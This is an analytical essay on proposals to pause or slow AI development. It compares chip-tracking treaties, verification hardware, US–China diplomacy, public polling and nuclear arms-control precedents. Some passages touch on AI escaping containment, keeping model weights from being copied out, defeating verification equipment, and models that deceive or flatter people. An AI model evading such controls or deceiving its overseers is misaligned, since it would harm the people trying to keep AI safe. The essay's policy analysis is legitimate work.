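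Amodei sounded firmer on the day the shares began trading. He promised that Anthropic would pace both training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control, and would not give in to business or political pressure (Anews). Taken literally, that could mean waiting for decades. The promise is hard to reconcile with a filing that makes slowing down depend on the rest of the industry, and with February's decision to make pauses depend on having a lead. The filing and the policy are probably the better guide to what Anthropic will do, because they cover what happens if its rivals keep going.

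Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed three days after Amodei's essay, implying that the industry didn't need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. He has a point, since every pause of 2026 was one company's decision. But a company that decides alone mainly weighs the harm it could be blamed for, and has less reason to consider how its next model will push competitors to hurry.

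Irving thinks coordination is easier than it looks. He says fewer than ten people, including the heads of the leading companies and a few national leaders, could slow AI development substantially if they all agreed. By comparison, millions of people would have to agree to burn less coal. But he complains that none of the chief executives wants to hear this argument, because they "only want to do the non-unilateral things". The summer's pauses are a small exception.

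Carlsmith is more optimistic about regulation within one country than about agreements between countries. A government can make all its companies wait at once, so none loses customers to a domestic rival by obeying. He doesn't think it would be unreasonable to require AI companies to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and to get a neutral party's approval before they proceed.

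The United States has so far chosen a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what the White House calls an Accord on Super Intelligence, according to the Associated Press. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No law enforces it, and the reported terms don't limit how fast companies may develop AI. Auditors might still support a later agreement to slow development, if companies let them report what they find.

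### Washington and Beijing

Trump has repeatedly ruled out a deliberate slowdown. After meeting President Xi Jinping in September, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he told other leaders that he opposed "anything to control or stifle SI" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). His administration uses "SI", short for "super intelligence", to mean AI in general. He also said in the speech that the technology had some bad elements and that people had to be careful.

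He was a little more open to rules after the summit. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". He also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". Someone who believes that, and also believes his country is far ahead, is close to the leader in the earlier example who would decline even a reliable treaty. But a large lead would also let a country slow down without falling behind.

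In September the US and Chinese governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They also agreed to a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. He also expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

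The announced result was about military AI. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decisions AI makes, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The two promises differ, since the second would allow a machine to launch a minor strike by itself. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the agreement will work. China's official news agency gave a vaguer account, in which Xi asked both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

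Bessent said the military pledge had nothing to do with competition, which is probably why both leaders could accept it. Neither country has to build AI more slowly to keep the pledge. In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in foreign data centres. Bessent told interviewers that American laboratories had to keep their lead because Chinese models were "dangerous".

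Small agreements can still build trust. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, says in The Straits Times article *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two governments may prefer to start with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, to show results and build mutual trust. The incident channel could build trust on AI if each side used it to report an embarrassing accident. A promise that nobody can check builds less trust, because neither side can tell whether the other is keeping it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

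### What the public wants

American polls have favoured caution for years, though the size of the majority depends on the question.

| Poll | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 US adults | Whether to pause some AI research | 51% for, 25% against |
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov, July 2023 | 1,001 US voters | Whether to slow AI development down or speed it up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
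| Gallup, April and May 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Whether to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly | 80% keep the rules, 9% develop as fast as possible |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64% not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |

The campaigners' 64% combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept superhuman AI once somebody had shown it was safe. The 80% in Gallup's poll support safety rules that might cause a delay, a much weaker demand than a delay for its own sake. Support is lowest for a pause. YouGov asked about one in the same month as Rethink Priorities and found 58% to 61% in favour, depending on how it described the proposal.

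The pollsters didn't mention a wait of ten or twenty years, or ask whether people would still want to wait if China didn't. A voter who favours slowing down might well change her mind if told that a rival would take the lead. The polls also predate the break-ins and pauses of 2026, which may have made people more worried.

Carlsmith thinks political will could change quickly as AI begins to affect people's lives. He cites Yudkowsky and Soares's example of the Allies, who mobilised 60 to 80 million people in the Second World War and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. Frightened governments can act on a huge scale, but the Allies were fighting a common enemy that was already attacking them. Delaying AI for a long time would require the United States and China to fear the technology more than each other.

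## How a wait of ten or twenty years would be enforced

If the American and Chinese governments came to fear advanced AI more than each other and agreed to hold it back for ten or twenty years, each would still want proof that the other was complying. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*, the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, and the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* all rely on tracking computer chips for most of that proof.

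### Why chips

Developers train a leading model on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Only a few companies can design these chips, including Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and only a few, such as TSMC in Taiwan, can manufacture them. The most advanced factories all depend on printing machines from one Dutch company, ASML. A country that wants another 10,000 chips has to get them from one of these factories, whereas an algorithm can be carried across a border on a memory stick. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) therefore calls computing power one of the most promising places to check what AI developers are doing.

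Large clusters of chips are also hard to hide. The treaty drafters measure computing capacity in H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. Each H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling. A hundred thousand of them use about 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use. A power company would notice the demand, and a satellite could photograph the cooling equipment. A cluster of sixteen H100s is easier to hide because it uses about 22 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building can supply.

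Counting chips measures danger only indirectly. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an ideal agreement might let a developer proceed once an international body had accepted its case that the system was safe. But safety research is too undeveloped for anybody to judge such a case reliably, so the amount of computation used in training has to serve as a stand-in. In the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI similarly argues that nobody has a way to measure intelligence, just as nobody had one for temperature before the thermometer. He uses computing power as the best available substitute and wants other rules alongside it.

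### Three designs

In the first phase of *A Narrow Path*, national laws would forbid AI systems that improve other AI systems, systems that can break out of the environment they run in, and systems whose behaviour nobody can bound in advance. They would also limit how generally capable a model may be. Developers would need a licence to train a large model, and a regulator could stop a training run, withdraw the licence, prosecute staff or dissolve the company. A second phase adds international institutions, including a safety commission, a tribunal and a joint research laboratory, so that competition between countries doesn't undo the national laws. ControlAI follows the same order in *The Direct Institutional Plan*, its campaign for individual countries to legislate first and then build support for a treaty.

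The plan relies on regulators who are independent of politicians, and China has few of those. Between 2013 and 2017, local officials in some Chinese provinces under-reported pollution and disabled air monitors to protect local factories, until the central government sent its own inspectors. An AI company that brings a province jobs and prestige could expect similar protection. China's nuclear power stations are a better model because their regulators, though they answer to the Communist Party, also work with international inspectors.

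Scher and colleagues start with the treaty and put numbers in it. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that, so the draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build one. The limits count the arithmetic operations a computer performs during training:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, nobody may train a new model.
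- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs approval and monitoring, and may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Nobody may give an existing model more than 10²³ operations of further training.

These limits are strict enough that nobody could legally train an equivalent of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, though people could go on using R1 itself. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility open to inspectors. At half their rated speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations but only about two weeks to pass 10²², so small developers could break the approval rule fairly easily.

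The draft also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work, few enough that governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. A technical body would run the system under a council made up initially of the United States and China, each with a veto.

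Plan A uses the same chip tracking for a different purpose. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move them all into data centres that both countries can audit. Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek keep training models there, below a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same rate. People everywhere can use the results. Companies must publish their research so that none can build a secret lead.

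In the mid-2030s, development stops at models about as able as the best human experts. The two countries use these models to work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres, with network connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. They build more capable models only around 2040, once they are confident that their methods work. Plan A is therefore closer to very cautious iterative deployment than to a study period, since people build and use powerful systems throughout.

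| | *A Narrow Path* | Draft agreement (Scher and colleagues) | *AI 2040: Plan A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main control | Licences from national regulators | Fixed limits on training, enforced by treaty | A shared ceiling that rises over time |
| AI research | No AI that improves AI | Banned if it leads towards superintelligence | Public |
| Who may use AI | Anyone, within the licences | Anyone, for existing models and narrow tools | Anyone, from audited data centres |
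| Response to cheating | Shutdown, prosecution, later a tribunal | Sanctions, then steps to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project | Each country can destroy the other's newest data centres |

Under the deterrent in the last cell, each country builds its newest data centres where the other could attack them. A government that abandoned the deal would probably lose the computers it hoped to win with, so both countries have a reason to comply even if neither trusts the other. However, a misread sensor could lead to an attack on a nuclear power. Scher and colleagues' draft carries a milder form of the same danger, and they propose a process for settling disputes to keep such attacks rare.

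### Hidden chips

*Introducing Plan A* cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in enormous data centres, and investigators could trace many others through the sales records of Nvidia and TSMC. In a country with chips equal to 2 million H100s (a round number chosen for illustration), the remaining 1.5% would equal 30,000 H100s. Running at half speed, they could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, well over a hundred times the limit in the draft treaty. They would need about 42 megawatts, which a government could disguise next to an aluminium smelter or a hydroelectric dam.

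A hidden cluster of that size matters less under Plan A than under the draft treaty. The potential gain from cheating grows as the wait gets longer and stricter. Under Plan A, legal models keep improving, so a secret project with 30,000 chips would struggle to overtake them. Under a strict halt, legal models stop improving, and the same project could have the most advanced AI in the world within a year.

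The AI Futures Project's calculation that a hidden project would need more than ten years to give its owner a decisive advantage is doubtful. In the scenario, the deal takes full effect around 2030, about when an unrestricted race would have produced superintelligence. The hidden project would therefore need more than a decade for work that the leading companies would have finished in about a year. That is plausible if progress depends mainly on chips, because the project would have only about a sixty-seventh of its country's supply, but less so if its researchers can read everything that companies elsewhere have to publish.

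Inspectors also need to know what the declared chips are doing. They could start by visiting in person. Scher and colleagues want to add tamper-resistant devices to the chips to detect whether they are training a new model or running an existing one, which would allow fewer inspections. An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), concludes that countries could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of its schemes needs special hardware in each data centre, plus a separate centre, which both sides have checked and trust, where inspectors could analyse records without either side revealing its secrets.

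Engineers had begun to build some of this by 2026. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot on a rack of Nvidia chips. A network tap copies the data going in and out, and a trusted computer can repeat a sample of the work and compare the results. If the operator claimed to be answering customers' questions but was training a model, the results wouldn't match. The same article describes a test bed run by a start-up called Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes its findings, including the failures.

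Alexander expects the equipment to be ready in a year or two. He has recommended grants to groups that develop it, so he knows the field but also has a stake in it. A rack holds a few dozen chips at most and a large data centre has hundreds of thousands, so his estimate is probably optimistic for equipment that two hostile governments would rely on for their security.

Even with good monitoring, officials must still decide what to do about a warning. Plan A describes several ways its scheme could fail, and in most of them the equipment works, but regulators defer to the companies they oversee or approve a system because they badly want it to be safe. OpenAI's missed warnings before the attack on Hugging Face were a small example of the same problem.

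### Better algorithms

A limit on computation gets weaker as researchers find ways to train an equally good model with less of it. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 59,000 (3¹⁰) over ten years.

A 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing requirement halves about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. Over a decade, the two ends of that range lead to very different results. The table applies the estimate to a model that takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train at the start, roughly the size of the largest training runs of 2025.

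| Pace of improvement | Total gain in ten years | Operations then needed | Under the draft treaty | Time on 16 H100s at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every 14 months | 380 times | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | Banned | About 5 years |
| Falls threefold each year | 59,000 times | 8.5 × 10²¹ | No permission needed | 12 days |
| Halves every 5 months | 17 million times | 3 × 10¹⁹ | No permission needed | About an hour |

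At the slowest pace, the treaty's limit would just about hold for ten years. At the middle pace, a small company could legally train a model as good as the best of 2025 without telling anyone.

Projecting any of these rates ten years ahead is risky. Ho and colleagues measured how well models from before 2024 predicted text, and the trend may not apply to the abilities that make AI dangerous. Researchers also need large experiments to find many of the improvements, and would find fewer if nobody could run them. But progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues mention an estimate that the transformer, a model design that Google researchers published in 2017, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress.

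The draft allows the limit to be lowered every year, and in an emergency the head of the technical body can lower it for thirty days before the council has to agree. But to offset a threefold gain each year, the allowance of 16 H100s would have to shrink after ten years to less computing power than a mobile phone has. No government could inspect every phone, and Scher and colleagues say it would be wrong to try.

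A limit on chips can't sustain a wait of ten or twenty years alone unless progress in algorithms slows greatly. Even if algorithms became only about 26% more efficient each year, the limit would weaken by a factor of 100 in twenty years. This is the main reason Scher and colleagues would ban research, which they admit is normally a bad idea. They also worry that their treaty would fail if someone found a completely different way to build AI that needs few chips.

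Plan A aims to give the two countries what they need from the deal before people can train a dangerous model on the equipment in a university laboratory. Alexander accepts that no deal could be safe from cheating after that. The plan also tries to make most progress come from larger training runs, which inspectors can see. Companies would have less reason to look for a better algorithm if they had to share it at once. However, many of the most important discoveries in AI, including the transformer, came from people who published them freely, so a duty to publish may not discourage research much. It could also show everyone how to build a dangerous model that runs on modest hardware.

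### What happens when the wait ends

Critics of a pause also worry about an overhang, meaning unused capacity that builds up while people wait. If chips kept improving for ten years while nobody could use them for large training runs, companies could train a model far more powerful than any before it as soon as the limit ended. People would lose the chance to learn from the models in between. In the worst case, the pause would make the arrival of advanced AI more sudden without delaying it by much.

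Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts searched the history of other technologies for cases where progress had stopped for a while and then jumped to make up the lost ground. He found none, with the possible exception of the US Navy between the world wars.

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to stop building battleships, with a few exceptions, for ten years. They later extended the halt to the end of 1936. The US Navy received no new battleship between December 1923 and April 1941, then received ten in a little over three years. The new ships were much faster than the old ones because engines, steel and guns had kept improving. This looks like an overhang, although the war mattered at least as much. Congress paid for most of those ships because it feared Germany and Japan.

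Heninger's result is mildly reassuring, but few technologies have stopped for years while the things needed to build them improved, so he had few chances to find an overhang. AI could also catch up much faster than a navy, because a battleship took about three years to build, while a company that already had the chips could finish a large training run in a few months.

The designers of a long wait can deal with the buildup of computing capacity in two ways. They can limit chip production to keep the buildup small. The draft treaty tracks new chips but doesn't stop factories from making them, so it would leave a large overhang if it ended suddenly. Or they can lift the limit on AI development in steps, as Plan A does with its rising ceiling, and study the new models at each step. That works only if the agreement is still in force when the lifting begins. If the treaty collapsed in its twelfth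 year, everyone would rush to build more advanced AI at once, using chips that had improved for twelve years.

An overhang also doesn't cancel the benefit of the years before it. A sudden jump in capabilities would be less dangerous than the same jump today if researchers had learned in that time how to align a very capable system, but worse than steady progress if they had learned little.

### Keeping safety research legal

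The rules would defeat the purpose of a study period if they prevented safety research, but much of that research is hard to separate from research that makes models stronger. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers that people prefer. Researchers developed the method largely to make AI follow human wishes, but it also made ChatGPT useful enough to attract hundreds of millions of users, which greatly increased investment in AI.

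Each of the three designs would restrict a different part of this work. *A Narrow Path* would ban AI that improves other AI. Its rule covers any system that developers produced by mathematical optimisation instead of writing by hand, which includes almost every useful model. The ban would probably outlaw Chen and colleagues' automated researchers, which trained other models to stop deceiving and flattering people. That would remove the method that Jan Leike and others rely on to shorten the wait.

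The draft treaty would do less damage to experiments of that kind. Chen and colleagues' agents trained small models for half an hour at a time, which almost certainly took far fewer than 10²² operations. The research ban is a greater threat, because an official would have to decide in advance whether a project was about safety or capability, often before the researchers knew themselves. Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible, with explicit exceptions for safe, specialised uses such as driverless cars. They also note that governments already restrict nuclear and chemical research. But physicists can usually tell whether they are designing a bomb, while AI safety and capability are harder to separate, because a better way to train an honest model may also be a better way to train any model.

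Plan A has the least trouble with this because it bans little research. Safety researchers can work on strong models and share what they find, but so can everyone else, including the staff of any hidden project.

A compromise would be to regulate laboratories instead of research topics, as biologists did after Asilomar. Researchers could do sensitive work only at a few secure sites and release results after a review. But whoever controlled those sites would then have the most advanced AI in the world.

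### Who would run it

Carlsmith warns that efforts to hold AI back can concentrate power in whoever runs them. To stop anyone on Earth from training a large model, a regime has to know where the chips are, watch researchers and punish offenders. If it also runs the only laboratory allowed to continue, it alone decides when that laboratory's systems are safe enough to use, and for whom.

All three designs give a few governments a great deal of this power. Under the draft treaty, only the United States and China have vetoes at first. Alexander jokes that the rest of the world would join Plan A as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", in return for access to the AI and a share of the wealth. He calls their membership a nice gesture but not strictly necessary, because he thinks no other country could do much with AI alone. Indians or Brazilians might fairly ask why they should accept twenty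 years of rules made by two governments they cannot vote out.

Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian government could misuse chip tracking and the monitoring of researchers. But they argue that the present course is worse, because a private company would probably build superintelligence first, and between one and ten people might then control it. Miotti answers more generally that people don't regard the ban on building nuclear weapons in the back yard as tyranny.

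Scher and colleagues' comparison is strong for someone who expects superintelligence soon and thinks its makers could control it. To someone who expects AI to remain an ordinary tool for decades, a permanent inspectorate looks more dangerous than a normal competitive industry. Miotti's comparison depends on the size of what he wants to ban. Nuclear inspectors can ignore most people's work and equipment, but an AI inspectorate would need to inspect smaller and smaller computers as algorithms improve.

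Another weakness is how the regime would end. The draft treaty proposal suggests that restrictions could be lifted after alignment researchers have solved problems for years and agree on methods that would work for superintelligence. The officials who judged whether this had happened would lose their jobs and influence if they decided it had. An outside panel that could publish its own verdict would help, and so would a rule that the regime's powers lapse unless the members renew them. But that rule would also let one country end the wait by refusing to renew.

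A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement raised a different doubt about Plan A. He argued that a government that really believed superintelligence was coming would take over the private companies developing it, which would be simpler and more popular than the scenario's elaborate arrangement. This is a realistic possibility, since American presidents have seized private industries in wartime. Nationalization would put the inspectors, the laboratories and the army under the president.

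### What nuclear arms control achieved

The closest precedent for such a treaty is the effort to control nuclear weapons, which began with a failed plan. Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented it to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission in June 1946. An international authority would own or manage every mine and plant that could help make a bomb, and would search for secret ones. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

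The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and refused to give up its veto. It was already working on its own bomb, and the plan would have stopped that work while the Americans kept what they had learned. In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan failed without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

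China is behind in AI now, as the Soviet Union was in nuclear weapons in 1946. Alexander thinks this makes a deal easier, because a country that is losing a race should welcome an enforced tie. The Soviet leaders rejected Baruch's offer, but it would have frozen them in second place, whereas Plan A offers China an equal ceiling. The draft treaty is closer to Baruch's offer, because it lets everyone keep their existing models, and the best of those are American.

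The draft differs from his plan on vetoes. As worded, Article III requires the council to approve any surprise inspection of a suspicious site, and the council acts by consensus, so China or the United States could apparently refuse an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues use as a model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it, although no member has ever requested one. To make up for the possible veto, the draft also lets the two countries rely on their own satellites and spies.

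The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, was less ambitious than Baruch's plan and has lasted much longer. Five countries kept their nuclear weapons and promised to work towards disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire any, in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks on them by measuring their nuclear material, sealing containers, installing cameras and taking samples. It aims to detect in time if a country diverts enough material for one bomb, which it sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium. Chip inspectors would do similar work, though chips give off no radiation that could reveal a hidden store.

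In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is part of the reason, along with American promises to defend allies who might otherwise have built their own. The treaty also offers a model for including Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, in an AI agreement. Taiwan isn't a member of the treaty, because most countries don't recognise it as a state, but it accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest copying this arrangement for AI.

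Nuclear inspections have failed in several ways that matter for AI:

- India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, so its inspectors could not stop them.
- Iraq joined and accepted inspections of the sites it declared, while running a large secret programme elsewhere. Inspectors discovered how large only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The IAEA then sought wider rights to visit undeclared sites, but countries can decide whether to grant them.
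- North Korea was caught. In 1992 inspectors' samples showed that its account of its plutonium was false. Other countries spent years negotiating, North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and it tested a bomb in 2006.
- Iran kept to the main limits of its 2015 deal, according to the IAEA, until the United States withdrew in 2018. Iran began to exceed them the following year.

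Inspection was the main failure only in Iraq. In North Korea, the main failure was not acting on what inspectors found. The agreement with Iran collapsed because a new American president didn't want it, which better monitoring equipment wouldn't have prevented. A twenty-year wait for AI would have to last through at least four American presidential elections.

Agreements between the two largest nuclear powers also have a mixed record. Treaties between Washington and Moscow helped cut the world's nuclear warheads from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 now. Their last treaty limiting long-range weapons, New START, expired in February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation during the war in Ukraine. Alexander draws on this history to argue that the two countries should finish within a decade or two. Scher and colleagues respond to similar worries by making the treaty last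 as long as necessary, though they admit it may fail sooner.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been worth having even though it failed to stop four countries from getting nuclear weapons, because nobody has used one in war since 1945. If Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, their treaty would have to work without a single such failure. Governments would also have less warning of a violation. North Korea's first nuclear test came about 14 years after the first evidence that it was cheating, partly because plutonium is slow to produce. A country that withdrew from the AI treaty would still have all its chips and could start a forbidden training run the same week. Scher and colleagues considered having governments dismantle the chips and the factories, after which a country might need ten years or more to rebuild them. They decided against it because they wanted people to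 keep the AI they already use and thought governments would be even less likely to agree.
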